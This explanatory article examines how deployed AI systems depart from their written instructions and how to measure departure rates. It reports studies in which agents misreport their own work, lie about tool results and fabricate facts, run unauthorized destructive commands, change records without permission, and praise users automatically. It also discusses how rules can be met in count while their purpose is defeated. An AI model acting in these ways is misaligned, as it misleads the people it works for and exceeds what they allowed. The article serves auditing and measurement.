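# Specified and Observed Behavior of AI Systems in Real Deployments

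## What is specified and what is observed in a running AI system

An AI system's *specification* consists of the instructions, settings and policies that the people who build and run it use to define how it should behave, together with any behavior document that the model's developer publishes. Its *observed behavior* is what it did in recorded interactions with real users or real systems. The two often differ, and measuring by how much requires counting how often the system followed its rules in those records, because the same system can follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next.

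Suppose an online shop's customer-service assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The shop's one firm instruction to the assistant is never to promise a refund. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The assistant apologizes and, without approval from anyone at the shop, replies that the refund will reach the customer's account within five days.

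In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out requests after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so readers of the ruling can't tell whether the cause was an old script, a bad instruction or something else. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still describes chatbots that make up a policy where they have none.

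### The layers behind a reply

In the kettle case the model is the natural suspect. But several layers jointly produce the reply, and the fault can lie in any of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort such layers by where variation enters, and their running example is also a support assistant that handles refunds. For the shop, the layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | Who sets it | What someone has written down | A possible route to the refund promise |
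|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers, produced by training, that turn input text into predictions | The model's developer | Intended behavior, sometimes in a public document | Training rewarded replies that soothe upset people |
| System prompt: standing instructions that come before the user's first message | The deployer, here the shop | "Never promise a refund" | Another line reads "always resolve the complaint" |
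| Settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and reasoning effort (how much working the model writes before it answers) | The shop, within the developer's limits | Values in a configuration file | A high temperature makes an unlikely reply less unlikely |
| Harness: the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and manages its memory | The shop or a software vendor | Code, including rules for what to keep and what to cut | A long chat pushes the instruction out of the context |
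| Tools and retrieved documents | Other teams at the shop, outside suppliers | Tool descriptions, help articles | An outdated article offers refunds within five days |
| Serving stack: the hardware and software that run the model | The developer or a cloud company | Usually little that the shop can see | A tiny numerical difference tips a close choice |
| The user's own input | The customer | At most, terms of use | The customer pastes in an email in which staff seem to agree |

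Several of these parties give the model instructions, which can conflict. OpenAI addresses this in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. A few hard rules apply to everyone. The rest are defaults, which the shop or the customer can change within the limits of those rules. If the two disagree, the shop has higher authority, so a customer who insists on a refund promise should not get one.

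OpenAI's Model Spec covers the model but not the rest of the product, such as memory, custom instructions and monitoring. A company that has read it knows how OpenAI intends the model to behave, but still has to find out how its own harness, documents and settings affect that behavior.

### Three gaps

"The AI ignored its instructions" is a common complaint, and it can describe three quite different failures.

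Sometimes a written rule doesn't express what its designer meant. Suppose the shop's manager wanted the assistant to explain the returns policy freely and leave any commitment to staff, but wrote "Never promise a refund." Two careful readers could disagree about whether "your order qualifies under our 30-day policy" is a promise. An assistant that refused to tell customers whether a returns policy exists would obey the rule but defeat its purpose. OpenAI asks its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, which helps, but the manager still depends on the model inferring the intent correctly, so the reliable fix is to rewrite the rule.

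A good rule can also fail to reach the model. Someone may correct the prompt in a shared document while the old version keeps running, or the harness may change what the model receives partway through a conversation. In the agents that *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) examines, the agent's own summary replaces the history once the context grows past a set length, and each new session begins from documents in the agent's workspace. If a customer mentioned forty messages ago that an employee had already refused the refund, the summary may have left that out. A rule can also be published before any model has learned it. OpenAI, for example, usually aims its Model Spec zero to three months ahead of the present, and training may lag behind an update.

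In the remaining case, which is the failure most people have in mind, the model breaks a clear rule that was in its context. OpenAI acknowledges that this happens with its own models. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere.

A reviewer needs a record of the context the model received to tell whether a rule never loaded or loaded but failed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging that context along with the tool calls and their results, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where the system's behavior diverged from its specification. Many organizations keep the transcript and the current prompt, and assume that this prompt was in use when the transcript was produced.

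### Departures and what to divide them by

A *departure* is an interaction in which a rule of the specification applied and the system did not follow it. Departures are judged against the written text, so they can occur when a prompt never loaded as well as when the model breaks a prompt it received. Following a badly worded rule to the letter is not a departure, so a system with no departures may still not be the assistant anyone wanted.

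The *departure rate* is the number of departures divided by the number of occasions on which the rule applied. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies in a week, 200 of them concern refunds, and 10 of those promise a refund. The departure rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Dividing by all replies would give 0.1%, which mostly reflects how rarely refunds come up. If a faulty batch of kettles tripled the refund requests, that figure would rise to about 0.3% even if the assistant handled them the same way as before.

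A search for customers who typed "refund" would miss some of the occasions when the refund rule applies, because the rule also applies when the assistant brings up refunds unasked.

Then there is the unit. A *turn* is one message in a conversation, and an assistant turn is one reply by the model. If a rule applies at every assistant turn and the system breaks it with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one departure in $n$ turns is

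$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the probability of at least one departure in a conversation with 20 assistant turns is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A customer who has four such conversations in a year has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one departure.

Those figures hold only if turns are independent. In a real conversation they usually are not, so departures tend to cluster. The model's context includes its own earlier replies, so one refund promise makes a second more likely. A customer who pushes tends to keep pushing. An outdated help article, once retrieved, may stay in the context until the conversation ends.

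The same rate of departures per turn can affect very different numbers of conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations of 20 assistant turns each contain 200 departures, a rate of 1% per turn. If the departures were scattered at random, they would affect about 182 conversations. If they were packed twenty to a conversation, they would affect only ten (1%), and every reply in those ten would be a departure. If no two fell in the same conversation, they would affect 200 (20%). Anyone who wants to know how many conversations went wrong therefore has to count conversations.

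Real data sets also leave the choice of unit open. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, worked from a record that can be counted as 17,930 turns, 687 sessions or 185 participants. If the system had broken some rule exactly once per session (a hypothetical rate), the violations would have affected every session and every participant but fewer than 4% of turns. Published departure rates vary widely, and comparing any two requires knowing what each was divided by.

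### Why one correct answer proves little

Before launch, the shop's manager types "I want a refund" and gets a polite, correct answer. This one test is weak evidence that the assistant will follow the rule reliably. An assistant that breaks the rule 5% of the time will pass a single test 95% of the time and ten in a row about 60% of the time.

Chance comes in because the software usually draws the reply at random. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of that token is

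$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy version in which a support assistant has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

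If the last column were the forbidden refund promise, the assistant would make it in anywhere from roughly one reply in a thousand to about one in thirteen, depending on the temperature, even though the model and its scores are the same in every row. A manager who tried the assistant once would most likely miss it at any of these temperatures. Each token drawn also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply, or which tool the assistant runs.

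At a temperature of zero, the software is normally set to choose the top-scoring token every time. This removes the deliberate randomness, but identical requests can still get different replies. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers variation in server load, and therefore in batch size, the main reason for the different replies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests from 2024 and 2025 in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. Those tests used older systems, and the size of the effect may well be different today.

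Customers will not use the manager's words, either. They will write things like "so you'll sort out my money, right?" Wording matters even when the task stays the same. *AlienBench* (2026), a test in which models invent alien creatures, found that rewording the prompt changed scores, and it advises against comparing results from different wordings.

Testing can still be informative, because averages can be steady even when individual results vary. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that only 80% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, yet the models' overall scores hardly changed between runs, with a correlation of at least 0.98.

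*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the gap between being usually right and being reliably right. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them, grouped into families of four closely related questions. The study ran 18 models on them several times. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in repeated attempts was enough. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

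Those figures are not a forecast of how a shop's own assistant would perform. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so the exam is harder than it looks. The variants are related questions, not rewordings, so part of the drop reflects real differences between questions rather than chance. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which seldom comes up in a typed dispute about a kettle. But every task was a single turn with no tools or harness, so the exam leaves out much of what makes a deployed system's behavior vary.

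## How often deployed systems depart from their instructions

Measuring how often a deployed system breaks its rules requires checking *production traffic*, the interactions of real users with the released system, against those rules. A *grader*, either a person or a model, decides whether an interaction breaks a given rule. Few people outside the companies that run these systems have both the transcripts and the instructions. Nepal and colleagues had both, and they knew of no earlier field study that had checked a deployed agent's transcripts against its system prompt.

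### One model under two prompts

The transcripts come from a randomized trial of a career-reflection program for young adults. Some participants spent four days talking with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in a plain survey form. The trial ran twice in 2025, first with students in one metropolitan area and then with a national online sample. The students had found the agent repetitive, so the researchers rewrote its system prompt between runs.

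The same model did the same four activities under two sets of instructions. For the students, a prompt cast the agent as a "facilitator," and it sent 2,382 replies to 63 people. For the national sample, a looser prompt cast it as a "conversation partner," and it sent 6,935 replies to 122 people. Nepal and colleagues tested language models against two human coders, then used them to label every reply for moves such as praise, advice and challenge.

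| Behavior | Facilitator prompt (students) | Partner prompt (national sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies | "Concise"; 24% of replies had at most two sentences | One or two sentences; 72% of replies complied |
| Scripted ending | Required; present in 97% of sessions | Required; present in 98% of sessions |
| One question at a time | Required; 39% of replies demanded two or more answers | No such rule; 42% demanded two or more |
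| At least 15 responses from the participant | Required; 7% of sessions got there | No such rule |
| Praise | Only when appropriate; in 84% of replies | Not automatically; in 51.7% of replies |
| Challenge | No such rule; in 1.1% of replies | Required; in 1.2% of replies |
| Restating or summarizing | Encouraged; in 89% of replies | "Occasionally"; in 84% of replies |
| Advice | Invited; in 20% of replies | Not mentioned; in 8% of replies |

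A sentence limit or a scripted ending is a *countable rule*, which anyone can check by counting or matching text in the output. Rules about praise and challenge are *dispositional rules*, which concern manner and take judgment to check.

The explicit length cap seems to have worked fairly well. Under the partner prompt, 92% of replies stayed within three sentences, so most of those that broke the cap ran over by a single sentence. The scripted endings nearly always appeared, as did the fixed wording for participants who mentioned self-harm or wanted to stop early, though that wording applied in only a handful of turns.

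The partner prompt's instruction to ask "gently challenging" questions had no visible effect. The agent challenged participants in about 83 of its 6,935 replies under that prompt, and just as rarely under the facilitator prompt, which did not mention challenging them. The instruction set no target, so it is unclear what share of replies would have satisfied it. But 55% of participants under the partner prompt were never challenged in any session, and for them the agent failed to follow the instruction on any reading.

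Praise is similarly hard to interpret. The partner prompt included an instruction not to "automatically validate everything," and an agent that praises half the time is not, strictly, praising everything. The 51.7% therefore measures how often the agent praised rather than how often it departed from its instructions. Excluding brief openers such as "Great," the agent praised in roughly a third of its replies.

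Better evidence of a departure comes from testing whether the agent praised participants "automatically." Nepal and colleagues compared how often it gave praise after different kinds of participant behavior. The rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether the person was exploring options, describing a bad day, revising a plan or typing fewer than ten words. It rose to 67% only after a participant committed to something. The rate would presumably have varied more if the agent had praised selectively.

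### Where the pattern breaks

Nepal and colleagues report that every rule the agent followed was countable. They also point out that the agent did not follow every countable rule, since two in the facilitator prompt failed badly.

The agent broke the rule to ask a single question at a time in 39% of its replies. (The figure was similar under the partner prompt, but that is not a departure because that prompt had no such rule.) Only about 16 of 230 sessions reached the required minimum of 15 participant responses, and the average was nine. That minimum may be unusually hard to meet, because the agent has to keep count across a whole session and the student has to keep answering. Neither difficulty applies to the single-question rule, which the agent could have followed within any one reply.

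Dispositional wording may also have some effect. Praise fell from 84% of replies to 52% when the researchers replaced a mild caution with a firmer one. But the participants changed too, from students to a national sample, and the students may simply have drawn more praise from the agent. The data can't separate the two explanations.

The comparison on challenge is less vulnerable to this confound. The new participants could have hidden a real effect only if they reduced challenge by almost exactly as much as the new instruction raised it. The comparison has another weakness, because the two human coders agreed less on challenge than on any other label. Still, challenge could have been common only if a grader missed nearly every real case.

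Compliance also declined during sessions, which an average over the whole session doesn't show. Early in a session, 82% of replies fit the two-sentence cap, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. Compliance was lowest in the third activity, where the script called for three concrete steps with four details each and the agent tended to put several questions in one message. A test of only a few turns before launch would have given a figure closer to 82% than to the 72% that participants got overall.

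The researchers had tried to restrain the agent's praise, but praise showed no link to any outcome in the trial. The script also told the agent to get each participant to settle on one goal, one obstacle and so on, and the agent complied, often asking again when someone hesitated. Participants who received more of these demands for a decision ended the trial with more doubt about their career plans, even after an adjustment for how doubtful they had been at the start.

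That association was the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it is based on 107 people. Hesitant people would also naturally receive repeated demands. The association therefore doesn't show that obeying the script caused harm, but it suggests that a departure rate is a poor guide to which behavior matters most.

These findings all concern GPT-4o as it ran in 2025, which is now an old model. Nepal and colleagues present the figures as a dated baseline for repeating the audit on newer models.

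### Misbehavior rates in ChatGPT

An audit of about 9,300 replies can find a behavior that occurs in half of them, but it will probably miss one that occurs once in 27,000 replies. Estimating the rates of rare failures requires much larger samples, and the companies that develop the models hold most of those.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published such rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their main aim was to forecast the rates before release, but to check the forecasts they also had to measure what happened afterward. They drew about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, and had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the final reply in each for 20 categories of behavior. These are OpenAI's own categories of unwanted behavior, not a line-by-line reading of its Model Spec. Eight of them give an idea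 of the range:

| Category | What counts | Per 100,000 assistant turns | Roughly one turn in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 | 310 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 259.1 | 390 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 | 410 |
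| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 206.8 | 480 |
| Sexual content | Produces sexual content that OpenAI disallows | 110.2 | 910 |
| Harassment | Abuses or threatens a person or group | 63.4 | 1,600 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the assistant | 32.1 | 3,100 |
| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 27,000 |

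The 20 categories add up to about 1.4% of turns. One reply can fall into several categories, so the share of turns with any problem is at or below that total. The career agent's figures are much higher, but they measure something different.

Some of the definitions are narrow. "Fabricated facts" covers only cases in which the model's written reasoning shows that it had grounds to doubt what it then told the user. It excludes mistakes that the model gave no sign of noticing. The figure of 322 per 100,000 therefore can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT's factual claims are wrong.

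The denominator matters even more. OpenAI divided by all assistant turns, which understates how often the model departs from a rule that seldom applies, as in the refund example. This is a small problem for fabricated facts, because most replies contain some claim, but a large one for self-harm. If, for illustration, self-harm came up in one turn in a thousand, the rule would have applied 100 times in 100,000 turns, and 3.7 failures would make a departure rate of 3.7%, a thousand times the published rate. The published rate is therefore the wrong one for judging how the model treats a person in crisis, though it is still the right one for estimating how many such replies ChatGPT sends in a month.

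The rates for rare categories are also based on few cases. In a sample of 700,000 turns, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 flagged replies, so a handful more or fewer would change the rate noticeably.

Williams and colleagues left out a good deal of traffic:

- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies build products on the model
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI employees' own use
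- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models

These figures exclude conversations through the API, such as those with a shop's assistant that runs on GPT-5.4. They also exclude much workplace use and requests to summarize an uploaded contract.

The rates are also less stable than their reported precision implies. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns, while needless requests for confirmation, another of the 20 categories, fell from 45 to 18. Among the earlier GPT-5 models, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, though OpenAI also changed system prompts during that period.

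### One customer-service agent, five rates

Evidence about the excluded business traffic has to come from other sources. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a live system much closer to the kettle shop's assistant. The company T-Tech built an agent that answers customers' questions about referral offers, in which a customer earns a bonus for inviting a friend. The agent replaced an older bot that followed 20 predefined scenarios.

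The grading was unusually careful. Professional assessors reviewed random samples of live conversations without knowing which system had produced them. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category. Even so, the work yields five quite different failure rates for the same agent:

| What the graders counted | Rate | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual claim that the agent's sources did not support | 0.6% | 800 live conversations in a trial that compared several candidate agents |
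| Segments with a critical error | 0.7% | 722 segments from a later live test against the old bot |
| Text answers that a model grader flagged for hallucination | 8.6% | 500 past conversations, offline |
| Interactions with at least one consultation error | 9.3% | The live test against the old bot |
| Consultations with an error | 12.07% | 13,615 consultations after launch |

Only about five segments contained critical errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%, still well under the company's 5% limit. The broader "consultation error" category includes milder failures, such as advice unrelated to the customer's needs. Errors in this category occurred in roughly one conversation in ten.

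The offline hallucination rate of 8.6% is about fourteen times the 0.6% rate of unsupported claims recorded after launch. Several differences could account for the gap. The offline set contained only conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, so it was harder than normal traffic. A model, GPT-5.5, graded the offline set, while a panel of people graded the live conversations. The offline test also counted distorted evidence and broken response rules as hallucinations, along with unsupported claims. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed. A manager who saw only the offline figure would have expected a much worse agent than customers got. The 0.6% figure, however, leaves out most of the mistakes that the assessors recorded after launch.

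The rise from 9.3% to 12.07% after launch may not mean that the system got worse. The live test covered 747 reviewed interactions across both systems. If about half of them involved the new agent, the margin of error on its 9.3% is roughly three percentage points either way. Stoianov and colleagues also warn that the mix of customers and the review samples may have differed between the two periods.

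The comparison with the old bot is much firmer because the company assigned customers to the two systems at random. In the same blind review, the old bot made at least one consultation error in 25.9% of interactions. Evidently, a system that follows a fixed script can also serve customers badly, and this one did so mostly by taking actions unrelated to their requests. Customers did not rate the new agent higher despite the improvement. Its average rating was slightly lower, a difference small enough to be chance, so satisfaction scores would have been a poor substitute for reading the conversations.

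### Coding agents and the developers who correct them

Workplace evidence is most plentiful for coding agents, partly because some developers publish their session logs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of these candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

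The agent violated an explicit constraint from the developer in 38.33% of the episodes, and in 49.49% of sessions run from the command line. Some violations were minor, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. Others went well beyond the request, as when one agent turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. In the more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands that nobody had authorized. The agent also misreported its own work in 22.58% of episodes, for instance by declaring success too early.

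These percentages are shares of the failures that developers noticed and complained about. If coding agents produced half as many failures of every kind, the shares would stay the same. Over the period studied, the overall rate of episodes fell, while constraint violations and misreporting grew as a share of them.

The totals work out to about 6,200 constraint violations, or roughly three for every ten sessions. The share of sessions affected is below 30% if some sessions contained several violations. The true number of violations is probably higher than the logged number, because developers who silently deleted the agent's code left no trace in the chat.

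The same arithmetic gives about 18 misreporting episodes per 100 coding sessions, while ChatGPT misrepresented its work 259 times per 100,000 turns. For the two rates to match, the average coding session would have to contain nearly 70 agent replies. The median session had only three developer messages in the code-editor tools and five in Claude Code, the largest of the command-line tools. This suggests but does not establish that misreporting is more common per reply in coding than in chat, because an average can be far above a median and the definitions and graders differ. OpenAI's figures also exclude its coding agent.

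User complaints are also an imperfect sign that a system departed from its instructions. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Baumann and colleagues in which users of coding agents pushed back in 41% of turns. Developers often change their minds once they see what the agent has produced, so some of that pushback follows work that did exactly what they first asked for.

### A benchmark with simulated callers

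One of the highest published figures comes from a benchmark in which an AI system played the caller instead of a real customer. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents five times on each of 213 scenarios from airline service, healthcare human resources and IT support. A model grader flagged at least one policy violation in 61% of all conversations. Agents often changed a record without the caller's explicit permission or made up a policy.

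That rate is much higher than the customer-service agent's 9% to 12%, for several reasons. Bogavelli and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures and did not tune the agents' system prompts. The voice agents could also change records, whereas the T-Tech agent could only look things up, so it could not commit one of the most common violations.

Counting by conversation adds to the effect. If each agent turn had an independent 4.6% chance of departing from instructions, 61% of conversations with 20 agent turns would contain at least one departure.

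Bogavelli and colleagues also caution against reading a low violation rate as good instruction-following, because an agent that stalls early has fewer chances to break a policy. Violation rates for the 12 agents ran from 28% to 88%, but the agent with the lowest rate completed only 66% of its conversations. Most of the rest ended with the agent falling silent. Another agent, built around Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model, had a violation rate of 48% over all its conversations and 63% over the ones it finished. The same caution applies to any live system that often hands customers over to a person or loses them partway through the conversation.

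### Why there is no overall rate

Side by side, the published figures look like this:

| System and traffic | What the grader counted | Type of rule | Unit | Rate | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career agent, trial participants | Reply longer than two sentences (partner prompt) | Countable | Reply | 28% | Counting |
| Same | Scripted ending missing (partner prompt) | Countable | Session | 2% | Matching |
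| Same | More than one question (facilitator prompt) | Countable | Reply | 39% | Model |
| Same | Fewer than 15 participant responses (facilitator prompt) | Countable | Session | 93% | Counting |
| Same | Praise (partner prompt; a frequency, not a departure rate) | Dispositional | Reply | 51.7% | Model |
| Same | No challenge in any session (partner prompt) | Dispositional | Participant | 55% | Model |
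| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, consumer traffic with exclusions | Fabricated facts | Honesty | Reply | 0.32% | Model with access to the reasoning |
| Same | Unsafe help with self-harm | Prohibited content | Reply | 0.0037% | Model |
| Customer-service agent, live | Critical error | Service rubric | Segment | 0.7% | Human assessors |
| Same, after launch | Any consultation error | Service rubric | Consultation | 12.07% | Human assessors |
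| Coding agents, shared logs | Violated developer constraint | Explicit instruction | Episode of pushback | 38.33% | Model |
| Voice agents, simulated callers (benchmark) | Any policy violation | Company policy | Conversation | 61% | Model |

Averaging the rate column would not show how often AI systems break their rules. The column mixes rates per reply, per conversation and per person, and one row covers only interactions that had already gone wrong.

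Converting everything to one unit would not fix this. The career agent's two session-level rules have departure rates of 2% and 93%, and their average depends on which rules the researchers wrote. A deployer could lower any system's overall rate by adding a few rules that no model would break. Weighting the rules by importance would be more sensible, but someone would have to decide how many needless compliments are as serious as one piece of unsafe advice about self-harm, and the total would mostly reflect that decision.

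Differences in traffic and graders also make rates hard to compare, even when the rule stays roughly constant, as the customer-service agent's 0.6% and 8.6% for unsupported claims show. A published rate is therefore weak evidence about anyone else's system, and the kettle shop can't learn from published studies how often its assistant will promise a refund.

Comparisons are reliable when nearly everything else is held constant. The fall in consultation errors from 25.9% to 9.3% is believable because the same assessors applied the same rubric to both systems over the same eight days, with customers assigned at random. A shop can run a similar comparison on a small scale by grading its old and new assistants on one rule, in one unit, with one grader.

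## Writing the specification as rules that can be checked

The kettle shop's manager can't say how often the assistant breaks "Never promise a refund," because the instruction doesn't specify when it applies or what counts as a promise. Someone has to decide both before a grader reads any transcripts. The first step is to find out which instructions the system receives.

### Collecting and splitting the instructions

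The prompt file is only one source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists system messages, user prompts, tool outputs and messages from other agents, and a coding agent may also load instruction files and tool descriptions with different levels of trust. The shop should add the help articles its assistant retrieves, the customer's saved preferences and the values of settings such as temperature.

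Sometimes there is no finished prompt to collect. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents. One of them, Google's Gemini CLI, builds its prompt when the program runs, and switches in the code control which sections are included, so Mason had to write software to assemble a readable version. A deployer can more easily save the complete text and settings that the model received for a few real requests and work from those.

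The next step is to split the text into single rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) splits OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules. OpenAI had marked 279 passages with short codes, but nearly a third of the 405 rules had no marker, so even a carefully organized document can contain more rules than its headings indicate.

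Xie and colleagues' criteria also work for shorter documents. A sentence counts as a rule if it tells the assistant how to behave, specifically enough that someone could judge whether it complied. "The assistant may refuse" is a rule because it grants a permission, but "the assistant may encounter errors" only describes something that might happen. A qualification stays with the rule it narrows. Xie and colleagues usually kept a sentence with several coordinated actions as one rule. For counting departures from the specification, it is safer to split the sentence wherever the assistant could do one part and skip the other. If "apologize and give the returns address" is a single rule, a grader will be unsure how to grade a reply that only apologizes.

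### The parts of a rule

Xie and colleagues recorded each rule's source passage and level of authority, when the rule applies, and what the model must then do. Measuring how often a model breaks a rule also requires a definition of a breach, a unit of counting and a tolerated rate.

The shop's manager wanted the assistant to explain the returns policy freely and leave any commitment to staff. "Never promise a refund" expresses only half of that, so it becomes two rules:

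| Part | No commitments | Explain the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only staff commit the shop's money | Customers can find out where they stand |
| When it applies | Getting money back comes up, whoever raises it, and the context holds no staff approval for this order | The customer asks about returning an item or getting money back |
| What is required | Leave the decision on this order to staff | Give the return window and the way to apply |
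| What counts as a breach | Saying or implying that this customer will be paid, or naming an amount or date for the payment | Withholding the policy or misstating it |
| Borderline case, decided | "Your order is within the 30-day window" is allowed; "your order qualifies for a refund" is a breach | A correct link with no explanation is a breach |
| Unit | Conversation | Conversation |
| Tolerated rate | 1% | 5% |

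The borderline cases settle the point on which two careful readers of the original instruction could disagree. Without the exception for staff approval, an assistant that correctly passed on an approved refund would count as breaking the rule.

The manager chooses the tolerated rates, and can do this more easily by converting each rate into an expected number of breaches. If refunds come up in 100 conversations a week, a rate of 1% means about one unauthorized promise a week, or about 50 a year, and the manager can consider whether the shop would honor that many. For a rule about self-harm, the tolerated rate may be zero. The team can't prove from a sample that a system meets that target, but setting it means the team should investigate every breach it finds.

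### Rewriting rules about manner

Refund promises are fairly concrete. Dispositional rules are harder, and the career-reflection agent broke them without anyone noticing at the time. Nepal and colleagues propose replacements for two of them. Their transcripts also show roughly how the old agent would have done under the new wording:

| Rule as written | Checkable rewrite | The old agent's behavior |
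|---|---|---|
| Don't be "overly agreeable" or "automatically validate" | At most one affirming clause per reply, and no praise in a reply that asks for a decision | 45% of its requests for a decision came with praise |
| Ask "gently challenging" follow-up questions | A second model writes one counterpoint per session, and the system logs and counts those delivered | At most 18% of sessions contained a challenge |

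The 18% is an upper limit, because about 83 challenging replies were spread over 457 sessions and some sessions may have had several.

The new wording still needs definitions. Nepal and colleagues counted a reply as a challenge only if the agent raised the doubt itself. Asking a contented participant whether their plan was realistic counted as a challenge, but inviting someone to expand on a concern they had already mentioned counted as a follow-up question.

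Nepal and colleagues expect that someone will notice when a rewritten rule fails, but they don't promise that models will follow the rewritten rules any better. The rewritten rule for challenging people also changes the system's design. It gives that job to a second model with no other task, because the first model hardly ever challenged anyone.

### Meeting the count and missing the purpose

An agent can satisfy a countable rule and still defeat its purpose, and this objection applies to both rewrites. Under "at most one affirming clause per reply", an agent could praise people in every reply except those where it asks for a decision. It would comply fully while praising far more often than the old agent's 51.7%. The second model could meet its quota by raising a trivial doubt, or by raising a doubt with someone who has just described a terrible day.

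That is a good reason to distrust the count on its own, but the vague wording protected the purpose no better. It makes more sense to record the purpose beside the rule, as in the shop's table, and have a person read some of the conversations that passed. Sometimes the purpose can be measured too. The test Nepal and colleagues used for "automatic" praise comes much closer to what the prompt's designers cared about than a cap per reply does.

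Pairing rules that guard against opposite failures also helps. An assistant could follow the "no commitments" rule by refusing to discuss refunds, but it would then break the "explain the policy" rule whenever a customer asked about them.

This problem is likely to get worse when a model drafts the rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on grading rubrics, reports that model-written rubrics favor surface features such as format and length and tend to neglect unstated constraints such as safety limits. It cites one result in which adding carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%. The drop may be smaller with current models.

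### Auditing the developers' own documents

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same procedure to the behavior documents that AI developers publish. The researchers extracted 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google DeepMind chatbot. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed situations to test it and wrote prompts for them. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, and collected answers from 16 models. Model judges then decided whether each answer complied with the statement.

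Their main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of a model's answers that the same model rates as compliant with its developer's document. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

This is a modest standard, since a model that misreads a rule may misread it the same way when it judges. Averaging over judges from all three companies, however, gave similar scores. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would draw out a mix of compliant and noncompliant answers, so the figures don't show how often models depart from the rules in real traffic. Google's low score is the hardest to interpret because, as Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to the company's models.

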